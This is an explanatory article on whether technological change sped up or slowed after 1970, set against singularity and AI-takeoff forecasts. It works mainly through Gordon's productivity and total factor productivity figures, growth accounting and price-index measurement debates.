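# Has technological change been speeding up, steady or slowing down? Comparing 1940–1970 with 1970–2000, and what the answer means for AI takeoff

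## What "accelerating" means, and how the two periods came to be compared

Technological change is the invention, improvement and spread of products, materials and methods of production. Writers have argued about its pace since at least the 1950s. Some hold that it keeps speeding up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Others hold that the world changed less in the thirty years after 1970 than between 1940 and 1970, when antibiotics, television, jet travel and nuclear power came into wide use. The dispute matters to the debate on artificial intelligence (AI) because some forecasts of superhuman machines start from the claim that progress has been accelerating, and some critics reject those forecasts by denying that it has.

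People disagree partly because they look at different sectors. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012), a review of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, grants that people whose lives centre on computers and the internet have seen unusually rapid progress, but argues that progress elsewhere has been very slow. It says the average American spends more time in the car getting to work and the shops than a generation earlier, and that services such as haircuts and restaurant meals have improved even less. *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that most people overestimate change in the few things around them that change quickly and overlook the rest. ITIF has a stake in this because it worries that belief in runaway change feeds hostility to technology.

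### Three readings of "more change"

Saying that one period brought more change than another can mean that some quantity gained more units, that its growth rate (the percentage it grew each year) was higher, or that its growth rate was rising. Acceleration, in the strict sense, is a rise in the growth rate.

Suppose an index of output per hour starts at 100, grows 3% a year for 30 years to reach about 243, then grows 1.5% a year for another 30 to reach about 379. The growth rate has halved, but the absolute gains are nearly equal, at 143 and 137 points, so progress looks roughly steady in points and much slower in percentages. Had growth stayed at 3%, the index would have ended at about 589, with a gain of 346 points in the second period. A later period can therefore add more points than an earlier one without any acceleration in the growth rate. In this example, growth of just under 1.6%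 a year would be enough for the second period to add more points than the first.

Much of the disagreement is also about the shape of the curve. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. At 3% a year, it is about 23 years. Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

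Hyperbolic growth eventually outpaces exponential growth because its growth rate rises with the level reached. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so if the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50, the third takes 25, and so on. These times add up to 200 years, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Slate Star Codex's *1960* explains one mechanism that could produce such a path: more people make more discoveries, which support a larger population, which then makes discoveries even faster.

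An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off near a limit. By ITIF's figures, the share of American households with a radio rose from 10% in 1925 to 68% a decade later, or about 21% a year. That rate could not have lasted another decade, because it would have put radios in about 460% of households. The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential curve, so a steep line on a chart doesn't show whether growth will continue. In *The Singularity*, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson took the pessimistic view that modern technology as a whole has already completed its S-curve, even though progress seems to be speeding up. He wrote that his mother's generation was born into a world of fire and horses and died in one of electronic networks and air travel, while his own would die in the world it was born into.

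### How the dispute developed

An early statement of the accelerating view appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Ulam gave the idea a single sentence, with no curve or date, and did not record which of the two men held the view or how firmly.

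In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler claimed, in a passage that ITIF quotes, that the changes then under way were probably bigger and deeper than the industrial revolution. Later sceptics chose that same year as the end of the fast period. His claim gives neither side much support, because both can accept that change was rapid up to 1970 and they disagree about what followed.

A forecast from the same years gives a better test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, projected past trends to list innovations they thought almost certain by 2000. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay checked their list. They had done well on electronics, foreseeing fax machines, pagers and instant electronic banking, though they missed the personal computer. In other fields they expected personal flying platforms, giant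 supersonic jets, undersea colonies and cities lit by artificial moons. Kay concluded that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have underestimated later progress in electronics and overestimated it almost everywhere else. Forecasts can fail because of bad guesses as well as slowing technology, but bad guessing alone is a less likely explanation for overestimates in so many fields. Kay also noted that productivity in most developed countries had risen less in the 25 years or so after 1970 than in the 25 before.

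Four years before Kay, the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin compared three spans of about thirty years in *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994). He listed electrified cities, radio, practical cars and aviation for 1903–1933, and computers, antibiotics, nuclear power and spacecraft for 1933–1963. He called the innovations since 1963 insignificant by comparison. Zubrin dated inventions loosely, crediting the first span with the DC-3 and the Hawker Hurricane, which both first flew in 1935, and the second with the SR-71, which first flew in 1964. He was also arguing that settling Mars would revive invention, and his examples are weighted heavily towards aircraft and spacecraft.

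Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is the best-known argument for the opposite view. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that people hold an "intuitive linear view", expecting the next fifty years to bring fifty years of progress at today's rate, although progress has historically been exponential. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twentieth century amounted to 25 years of progress at the current rate and the twenty-first will amount to 20,000. The larger figure follows from the doubling, since ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times today's pace add up to 20,460 years.

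If the ten-year doubling had held since 1940, 1970–2000 would have brought eight times as much change as 1940–1970, and anyone who lived through both periods should have noticed the difference. A yearly gain that doubles every decade means the quantity is growing at a steady rate of about 7% a year, so the schedule describes exponential growth, not acceleration in the strict sense. The larger problem is that the unit of change is unclear. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* asked what Kurzweil meant by "progress" and judged that his figure must be wildly wrong if the word had to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being.

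Some writers accepted neither position. One was the philosopher Russell Blackford, who first took up the question in 1998 in answer to Zubrin and returned to it in *Is technological innovation decelerating?* (2007). He agreed that the physically big things in rich countries, such as buildings, ships and planes, had changed little in kind since the 1960s. But he also thought that computers had changed how people live as much as the car and the contraceptive pill had. He warned, though, that a huge increase in computing power sometimes makes little difference to human life, partly because people underestimate how hard apparently simple goals are, such as getting a robot to walk.

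### Nordmann's grandmother

Alfred Nordmann made the sceptical case from his family's experience in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science born in 1956, wrote that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. In his own lifetime he counted the information age, the birth-control pill, Moon landings that led to little, and much biotechnology and nanotechnology that had not affected his life. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%.

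The mortality figure is Nordmann's best evidence, because it measures something people care about and does not depend on anyone's choice of inventions. It also shows how the choice of units affects the comparison. An 80% fall leaves only a fifth of the original deaths to prevent, so a later period could match it in percentage terms while saving far fewer children. The rest of his argument is weaker. It compares a life of about 80 years with one of 52, and it counts the computer among the changes in the grandmother's lifetime, though most people did not use one until after her death. One reader, who wrote that he agreed with Nordmann when he began the list, replied below the article with several dozen changes since about 1957, including pocket calculators, magnetic resonance imaging and container shipping.

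Nordmann also argued that even if innovation had accelerated, predicting superhuman machines from that trend would be mere extrapolation. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and they themselves expected physical limits to end it. Nordmann saw no justification for extending the curve to biology or the study of the mind.

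In reply, the Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* conceded that a middle-class American family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one today. The institute, which promotes nanotechnology, blamed organised opposition, which most easily targets technologies that consumers can see or that, like nuclear power, lend themselves to scare stories. It argued that basic science had kept advancing and had built up unused knowledge, which a more welcoming culture could turn into products "almost overnight". Opposition may well explain part of nuclear power's record. As a general explanation it remains an assertion, because the reply offers no measure of the unused knowledge, and one of its examples, quantum electrodynamics (the theory of light and matter), comes too early. Physicists had a workable version by about 1950, before Nordmann was born.

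### Three schools under one word

By this time "singularity" had several incompatible meanings. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which let forecasters date new technologies, AI included | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Toffler |
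| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence creates technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

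Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which implies that progress would have outpaced the old curve by then. Yudkowsky credited the word "singularity" to Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, although Ulam had used it in this sense in print in 1958. The history of 1940–2000 bears most directly on Accelerating Change, the only one of the three schools that makes claims about the past pace of technology.

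An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, each gain making further gains easier or quicker, until machines far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restates it as a machine that builds a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one in turn. In his notation, each improvement lets the system find further improvements k times as large. The gains cascade if k stays above 1 over a long enough range and die out if it falls below 1.

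Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously but sides with the sceptics on recent history. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him how he differed from Kurzweil. Yudkowsky answered that the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010. He also accepted that productivity in developed countries was stagnating, and said that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive.

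### Whose years?

The sceptics agree on the direction of change but divide the century at different dates. The economist Robert Gordon, whose argument Scientific American recounts, compares a "special century" that ended in 1970 with the decades since.

| Writer | Periods compared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zubrin | 1903–1933, 1933–1963, 1963–1994 | List of inventions |
| Kay | About 25 years before and after 1970 | Productivity |
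| Kay | 1939, 1969 and 1999 | Crossing the Atlantic |
| Nordmann | 1880s–1960s and 1956–2008 | Two lifetimes |
| Gordon | The century to 1970 and the years since | Growth and living standards |
| Yudkowsky, to Horgan | 1930–1970 and 1970–2010 | Overall judgement |

None of them compares 1940–1970 with 1970–2000. Kay's example of crossing the Atlantic comes closest. People crossed by ocean liner in 1939 and by six-hour flight in 1969, and the flight in 1999 was the same except for better seats. The two periods are still convenient to compare because they are equal in length and meet at 1970, which Kay, Gordon and Yudkowsky all use as a boundary.

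The choice of years can bias the result. A second period that runs to 2010 instead of 2000 includes the iPhone, which Apple released in 2007. A first period that begins in 1940 includes the crash programmes of the Second World War. The Moon landing of 1969 counts towards the earlier, fast period if the boundary is 1970, but towards the later, slow one if the boundary is 1963, the year Zubrin uses.

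## Productivity growth before and after 1970

Productivity statistics avoid some of these problems. They cover the whole economy year by year, so anyone can compare the same two periods without first listing important inventions. The simplest measure is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers get more machines or more schooling. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth left after deducting the growth of labour, skills and capital. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, calls TFP the best proxy available for the effect of innovation and technological change on growth.

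### How growth accounting works

The economist Robert Solow set out the standard method in 1957. For any year or period:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours and skills)

Capital's share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of buildings, machines and software. Labour's share is the rest, which goes to workers. Economists use these shares as weights because, if firms pay for each input according to what it adds to output, 1% more of an input with a 40% share raises output by 0.4%. The weights are somewhat wrong where firms can charge well above their costs.

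For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the output of American private businesses outside farming grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour input (hours and skills together) 1.1%. These rounded figures are consistent with a capital share of about 40%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's contribution | 0.4 × 2.7% | 1.08% |
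| Labour's contribution | 0.6 × 1.1% | 0.66% |
| Combined inputs | 1.08% + 0.66% | 1.74% |
| TFP growth | 2.6% − 1.74% | 0.86% |

The published figure is 0.8%, and the difference is due to rounding. The choice of shares has a modest effect. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. With that share, the same inputs would give TFP growth of about 0.75%.

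The equation is more convenient for comparisons over decades when written per hour of work. Growth in output per hour is then the sum of TFP growth, the contribution of education, and "capital deepening", which is capital's share times the growth of capital per hour.

Because TFP is a residual, it absorbs every error in the other figures, including errors in the price indexes that statisticians use to convert dollar sales into quantities. It can also understate technology's contribution to growth, because firms often buy machines that a new technology has made worth having, and growth accounting credits the resulting growth to capital.

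### The American record

According to Gordon, US output per hour grew 1.50% a year in 1890–1920, 2.82% in 1920–1970 and 1.62% in 1970–2014. Education and capital deepening contributed about the same amount in each period, so he attributes all of the faster growth in 1920–1970 to total factor productivity (TFP), which grew almost three times as fast then as in either of the other periods.

*Tech Slowdown Threatens the...* (2016), a review of his book on the blog Daily Quiddity, gives his TFP growth rates as 1.89% a year for 1920–1970 and 0.57% for 1970–1994. The rate recovered to about 1% in the decade to 2004. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of the same book reports that TFP grew even more slowly after 2004 than during the 1970–1996 slowdown.

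The growth rate of output per hour nearly doubled around 1920, then fell by about two-fifths after 1970. This record fits neither steady exponential growth nor continuous acceleration. The speed-up was already clear to economists by 1961, when Solomon Fabricant wrote that there was "little question" about the change in trend after the First World War (quoted in Gordon, 2018, *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*).

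Slower progress in education explains only a small part of the fall. Gordon cites estimates by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz that rising education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–1980 and 0.26 points in 1980–2005. Education's contribution therefore fell by 0.15 points, while growth in output per hour fell by 1.07 points between 1920–1970 and 1970–2006.

Gordon's figures also imply that output per hour rose by about 124% between 1940 and 1970 and by about 62% between 1970 and 2000. The first estimate assumes that growth in the 1940s matched the 1920–1950 average of about 2.96% a year, which is calculated from his rates of 2.82% a year for 1920–1970 and 2.61% a year for 1950–1970. The second estimate uses his rates of 1.50% a year for 1970–1996 and 2.38% a year for the following decade.

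Output per hour grew clearly faster in the first period, at about 2.7% a year against 1.6%, but it rose more in absolute terms in the second. An index that starts at 100 in 1940 reaches about 224 in 1970 and 363 in 2000, a gain of 124 points followed by one of 139. The second gain would still be larger unless output per hour grew by more than about 4.5% a year in the 1940s.

The later period looks worse when measured by TFP than by output per hour. If TFP grew at its 1920–1970 average from 1940 to 1970, at 0.57% a year until 1994 and at about 1% a year until 2000, an index starting at 100 would reach 175 in 1970 and 213 in 2000. The second gain is about half the first, even when measured in index points rather than percentages. The two measures differ because most of the growth in output per hour after 1970 came from capital and education. TFP therefore gives stronger support to the claim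 that technology slowed down, although it is less certain than output per hour.

### Moving the dates

The result might depend on using 1970 as the boundary, so the table applies the same method to windows that begin five or ten years earlier or later. The figures are approximate because the method assumes even growth within each of Gordon's periods, and growth was actually uneven.

| First period | Growth of output per hour | Second period | Growth of output per hour |
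|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1960 | 2.8% a year (132% in total) | 1960–1990 | 1.9% a year (74%) |
| 1935–1965 | 2.8% (128%) | 1965–1995 | 1.7% (65%) |
| 1940–1970 | 2.7% (124%) | 1970–2000 | 1.6% (62%) |
| 1945–1975 | 2.5% (109%) | 1975–2005 | 1.8% (69%) |
| 1950–1980 | 2.2% (94%) | 1980–2010 | 1.7% (67%) |

Growth was faster in the earlier period in every row of the table, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the dates. With the boundary at 1970, the gap is about 1.1 percentage points a year. Moving the boundary to 1980 cuts it to about 0.5, because the first period then includes the slow 1970s and the second includes all of the 1996–2006 revival instead of only its first four years.

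The slowdown probably began a few years after 1970. Gordon (2014), in *The End of U.S. Economic Growth Has Already Happened*, divided the data at 1972 and found that output per hour grew by 1.38% a year from then until 1996. His later figure for 1970–1996 is 1.50%. Together, these figures imply that growth was still nearly 3% a year in 1970–1972, unless data revisions explain the difference.

Measured productivity growth also depends on the state of the economy in the first and last years. Productivity usually drops when demand collapses and rebounds when demand recovers, so a period that starts in a slump and ends in a boom overstates the trend. Gordon therefore measures between years with similar unemployment rates (5.2% in 1920, 5.0% in 1970 and 4.6% in 2006). By that standard, 1940 is a poor starting point because the United States had not yet recovered from the Depression.

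### The 1930s, the war and the fast period

The years around the Second World War are the most disputed part of the American record. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that 1929–1941 was the most technologically progressive period of the century. Most of that period came before the United States joined the war, so wartime production cannot be the main explanation. If Field is right, comparing 1940–1970 with 1970–2000 leaves out most of the fastest years.

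Gordon places a "great leap forward" in TFP between 1929 and 1950 and credits it to New Deal legislation and war production. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts examined this claim using several alternative TFP series for the 1930s and 1940s. According to Gordon's summary, Crafts supported the leap, which appears in the modern national accounts. But in work with co-authors, Crafts attributed part of the measured growth of 1941–1947 to education instead of TFP. This makes technology look less important in those years but doesn't change the growth of output per hour.

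Crafts disagreed more sharply about the causes. He pointed out that new technical publications, private research spending and highway investment all fell during the war, while government regulation had grown very rapidly in the 1930s and 1940s. Gordon replied that unions, higher wages and shorter hours had raised productivity in the 1930s, and that wartime pressure led firms to learn better ways to produce. He added that the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945, and that the new tools had more modern designs.

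Both accounts of the war could be true. Factories can learn to use existing technology much better while researchers publish less, and that learning would raise TFP just as a new invention would. The government also paid for much of the new machine tool capacity. If estimates of private industry's capital left any of it out, the output from those machines would wrongly count as TFP growth.

The dispute, though, changes the comparison across 1970 less than one might expect. Output per hour rose by about 67% in the twenty years from 1950 to 1970, more than the 62% it gained in the thirty years after 1970, so the two thirty-year periods could be equal only if it had fallen during the 1940s. It is uncertain how much of the first period's lead came from technology and how much from the recovery from the Depression and the mobilisation for war. Starting the comparison in 1950 removes most of that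 uncertainty, and growth still drops from 2.61% a year in 1950–1970 to 1.50% in 1970–1996.

### Catching up in Europe and East Asia

Other rich economies slowed down even more than the United States. Gordon gives these growth rates of output per hour, in per cent a year:

| Region | 1950–1970 | 1970–1996 | 1996–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.61 | 1.50 | 2.38 | 0.93 |
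| Western Europe | 4.76 | 2.73 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | 6.71 | 3.47 | 2.47 | 1.45 |

These figures are weaker evidence about the pace of invention than they seem. In 1950 Europe and East Asia were rebuilding after the war. Depression and war had also delayed their use of inventions that American firms adopted between 1920 and 1950. A country in that position can grow very quickly by installing equipment that exists elsewhere, and its growth slows as the gap closes, regardless of the pace of invention. Western European output per hour grew about two and a half times between 1950 and 1970, while in the United States it grew by about two-thirds.

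Since this is labour productivity, it also includes the effect of replacing destroyed capital. Using TFP would remove that effect but not the catch-up, because a German factory that adopts an American method from the 1930s raises German TFP just as an original invention would. The United States was the technological leader for most of the period, so its slowdown is better evidence about the frontier.

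Gordon argues that the shared slowdown makes it more plausible that innovation was having less effect on productivity everywhere. The slowdown supports his explanation only modestly, because Europe and East Asia would have slowed down anyway. His explanation also doesn't easily account for the decade after 1996, when American growth revived while growth in the other two regions kept falling, although firms in all three could buy the same computers and software. Gordon writes that the reasons are not well understood, but productivity growth evidently depends on how businesses use a technology as well as on when someone invents it.

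What people remember also depends on where they lived. In Western Europe, output per hour grew 2.73% a year between 1970 and 1996, slightly faster than it had in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. Western European growth after 1970 was slow only compared with the exceptional postwar recovery.

### What else moves TFP

The official definition of TFP is broader than technology. It combines the effects of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources and other factors, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

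The business cycle is the easiest of these other influences to see. Official TFP rose 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022, and rose 1.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024. The 2021 jump came as American firms recovering from the pandemic put underused staff and equipment back to work. The cycle also affects individual industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that TFP fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023, and output fell in 64. When orders drop, firms keep most of their machines and some of their idle workers, so output falls faster than inputs. TFP growth over a few years is therefore weak evidence about technology, and only averages over a decade or more are much use.

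Reallocation can last much longer. A worker who leaves a low-productivity farm for a factory raises average output per hour even if neither workplace adopts anything new. This source of growth shrinks once most of those workers have moved, and Gordon counts the shift from a mainly rural country in 1870 to a mainly urban one in 1950 as a change that could happen only once. Movement between firms can also raise productivity, because young firms often bring in better methods and draw workers away from less productive competitors. Gordon notes in *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016) that firms no more than five years old employed 19.2% of American workers in 1982 but only 10.7% in 2011. This decline could slow TFP growth even without a shortage of inventions.

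Regulation plausibly caused some of the slowdown, since American environmental rules expanded greatly in the early 1970s. A power station that fits filters uses more capital and labour to produce the same electricity. The national accounts do not count the cleaner air as output, so measured TFP falls even though people may be better off. Cars are an exception, because official price statisticians treat compulsory anti-pollution equipment as an improvement in quality. Regulation cannot be a complete explanation, because by Crafts's account it also grew very rapidly in the 1930s and 1940s, when TFP was rising unusually fast.

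The slowdown began closer to the 1973 oil shock than to 1970. More expensive energy can make machines that use a lot of fuel unprofitable to run, while the statistics still count them as capital. The shock also hit all the rich countries at once. But the oil price collapsed in 1986, and American productivity growth did not recover until 1996. Energy may have contributed to the initial drop, but it is a poor explanation for such a long slowdown.

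Some economists blame weak investment for slow productivity growth. According to Gordon, net investment fell from an average of 3.45% of the business capital stock in 1950–1986 to 2.60% in 1987–2007 and 1.50% in 2010–2015. He accepts that this slowed the growth of output per hour but thinks much of the causation runs the other way, since firms invest less when they expect slow growth and have fewer worthwhile innovations to install. Investment seems to matter more for the recent slowdown than for the first one, because net investment remained high relative to the capital stock until 1986, well after productivity growth had fallen.

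All this weakens the case for using TFP to measure technology, but it does not reverse the comparison. Explanations other than technology would have to account for a gap of more than one percentage point a year that lasted, apart from one decade, for more than forty years. No single explanation does, though several together might explain a good part of the gap. Growth accounting cannot separate them from technology because it puts them all in the same residual.

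### Gordon's forecast and the figures to 2026

Gordon used the record since 1970 to forecast growth in American output per hour for 2015–2040. He started from the average of 1.38% a year in 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, leaving out the decade in between, which he treated as a single burst of gains from computers and the internet. He then subtracted 0.18 points for slower progress in education. His forecast was therefore 1.20% a year, compared with actual growth of 2.26% a year in 1920–2014.

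The rest of the forecast has little to do with technology. Gordon subtracted 0.40 percentage points because retirement would reduce hours worked per person, 0.40 for rising inequality, and 0.10 for the higher taxes or lower benefits needed to control public debt. He therefore forecast that the typical person's after-tax income would grow 0.3% a year, compared with 1.69% in 1920–2014. His productivity forecast assumes that innovation will continue at roughly its recent pace, which would leave output per hour 35% higher in 2040 than in 2015. Critics have sometimes misread him as predicting the end of innovation.

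Leaving out the good decade lowers the forecast. If Gordon had started from the full 1970–2014 average of 1.62%, the same deduction for education would have given growth of 1.44% a year, and output per hour would rise by about 43% by 2040. He left the decade out because offices, shops and banks had largely finished replacing paper by 2005. But a forecaster who assumes that such bursts of growth never recur will predict slower growth than one who expects another every few decades.

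Gordon also challenged more optimistic historians to state what their predictions require. Joel Mokyr had written that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the 150 years since the Civil War. Gordon took "the foreseeable future" to mean 50 years. Productivity had grown about 2% a year since 1865, so matching 150 years of change in 50 would take growth of about 6% a year. The calculation is fair if productivity is the right measure of how much life changes, but Mokyr need not accept that it is.

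Official figures show faster productivity growth since 2019 than Gordon expected. His forecast covers the whole economy, while the usual official series covers businesses outside farming, where productivity tends to grow faster. In an earlier forecast for 2007–2027, Gordon equated 1.7% growth in the whole economy with 2.05% in that sector. If the same difference applies, his later forecast of 1.20% corresponds to about 1.55% in that sector. Output per hour in the business sector grew 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but The Tribune reports growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019.

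That is a recovery from a weak decade, and so far it has only brought growth back to its long-run average. Growth has averaged 2.1% a year since 1947, which combines the fast years before the early 1970s with the slow ones that followed (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was also 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

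The quarterly growth rate was more striking, at an annualized 3.6%, but single quarters are unreliable. Statisticians had just revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. The third-quarter figure may well rise too, since RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Commerce Department had raised its estimate of that quarter's economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

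TFP shows less sign of a revival. The official series averaged about 1.3% a year in 2021–2025, including 0.8% in 2025. That is well above Gordon's 0.57% for 1970–1994 but below his 1.89% for 1920–1970. Most of the improvement comes from the 2021 rebound, and without that year the average drops to 0.7%.

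## Whether the slowdown after 1970 is an error of measurement

All of these productivity figures depend on price indexes. Tonnes of steel can't be added to haircuts, so statisticians add up what people spend and divide by a price index to remove inflation. If spending rises 5% and the index rises 3%, measured real output grows by about 2%. If prices really rose only 2%, output grew by about 3%, and the measured growth of output per hour and TFP is also about one percentage point too low.

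The slowdown could therefore be an illusion. Technology may have kept improving products as fast as before, while statisticians mistook some of the improvement for inflation or left it out.

### What price indexes leave out

Statisticians build a price index by following the price of the same item from month to month. This works well for sugar but badly for products that change. The economist William Nordhaus gives the example of light in a review of Gordon's book for The New York Review of Books. Lighting a room at 800 lumens for 50,000 hours takes about 50 ordinary bulbs, which cost $50, and $300 of electricity. One LED bulb does the same job for $5, plus $30 of electricity, so the price of light has fallen by 90%.

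The official index shows none of this fall. Statisticians "link" the LED bulb into the index by following its price from the month it enters and assuming that a dollar buys as much light as it did before. A household that switches to LEDs spends a tenth as much on lighting. On that assumption it also consumes a tenth as much light, although the room is as bright as before.

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the true price of light back to Babylonian times. He found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth of the price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, or roughly 3.6% to 4% a year over about 190 years. The effect of this error on measured growth in the whole economy depends on how much people spend on light. If lighting takes 1% of spending, an error of 4% a year lowers the measured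 growth of total output by only 0.04 percentage points.

Products with no predecessor are harder for a price index to handle. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* puts American output per person at nearly thirty times its 1776 level, but points out that many modern goods were unavailable then at any price. An index can track the price of antibiotics once they are on sale, but there is no earlier price from which to calculate what their arrival was worth.

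The national accounts leave out free products almost entirely, because nobody spends anything on them. The advertising that funds a search engine is included only as a cost of what the advertisers sell. The same was true of broadcast radio and television long before the internet.

Errors can also make growth look faster than it was. According to Prospect's *Will our children really not know economic growth?* (2016), another review of Gordon's book, flying from Boston to Washington took longer and was less comfortable than 40 years earlier. If statisticians treat the two flights as the same product, they miss the fall in quality and overstate output.

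### Adjusting the price of a computer

Statisticians have a partial remedy in the hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. For computers, a simple version is:

log(price) = a + b × log(speed) + c × log(memory) + d × (1 if sold in the second year, 0 if sold in the first)

The statistician collects the price, speed and memory of many models sold in two successive years, then finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the data. The number b measures how price varies with speed among machines with the same memory sold in the same year, and c does the same for memory. The number d measures how much the price of a machine with the same speed and memory changed between the two years.

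Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.3, and a typical computer costs $2,000 in both years but has twice the speed and memory in the second. Doubling both multiplies the price by 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, so the second machine is worth about 74% more at any one year's prices. Since it still sells for $2,000, the price of a computer with a given speed and memory has fallen to 1/1.74 of its earlier level, a drop of about 43%.

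The adjustment has a large effect on measured output. If sales rise from $10 billion to $11 billion, real growth is 10% with an index based on the typical price tag and about 92% with the hedonic index.

A hedonic regression can still understate or overstate improvements in quality. It misses features that the statistician left out, such as reliability or weight, and it counts extra speed as extra output even if the owner only types letters. It also can't value the first computer, because there were no earlier models to compare it with.

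In 1985, American statisticians began using hedonic prices, which adjust for changes in quality, for computers in the national accounts. The computer industry, which is most often cited as proof of continuing rapid progress, is therefore one where they try hardest to measure improvements in quality.

### The error has to grow

Unmeasured growth can explain the slowdown only if there was more of it after the slowdown began than before, so evidence that growth figures are too low is not enough to show that the slowdown is an error of measurement.

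Measurement error can explain the whole slowdown only if the error grew after 1970. In Gordon's figures, measured TFP growth was roughly 1.9% a year before 1970 and 0.6% after. If the statistics understated growth by one percentage point a year in both periods, true growth fell from 2.9% to 1.6%, which is still a drop of 1.3 points. Removing the drop would require the error to grow by 1.3 points, for example from 1.0 to 2.3.

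A constant error does matter if we count absolute gains instead of growth rates. At the measured rates, the second thirty years add less than half as many index points as the first. At the corrected rates, an index that starts at 100 reaches 236 after thirty years and 380 after sixty, so the second gain is slightly larger (144 points against 136). With one percentage point a year of unmeasured growth, technology could therefore have added more after 1970 than before, even though its growth rate fell just as far.

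The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain. Nordhaus combined several official and historical series in his review and found TFP growth of about 2.0% a year in 1948–1970 and 1.0% in 1970–2014. On those figures, measurement error would have to grow by one percentage point, instead of 1.3, to explain the slowdown.

### How large the error is, and when

The Boskin Commission, a panel of five economists that included Gordon, reported to the US Senate in 1996 that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points of this to new products and better quality. Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of American output, so an error of 1.1 points in consumer prices would lower measured output growth by roughly 0.7 points. Even if the index had been perfect before 1970, which nobody claims, this would be too little to explain the gap.

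*The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (1988), by Martin Baily and Gordon, is the most direct study of the original slowdown. They examined the industries where economists most suspected measurement errors and found many, but the errors did not worsen enough after 1973 to explain more than a small part of the slowdown. Gordon has since built much of his career on the view that the slowdown is real, but this study came nearly thirty years before his book.

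*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, examines a less obvious error, which arises when products vanish from the shops. Statisticians often assume that a vanished product's price, adjusted for quality, would have changed as much as the prices of products that survived. But many products vanish because a competitor has launched one that is better value, and the assumption misses that gain. The paper estimates the missed gain from the market share of surviving businesses, which should fall when newcomers offer better value. It concludes that official figures for 1983–2013 missed at least half a percentage point of growth a year.

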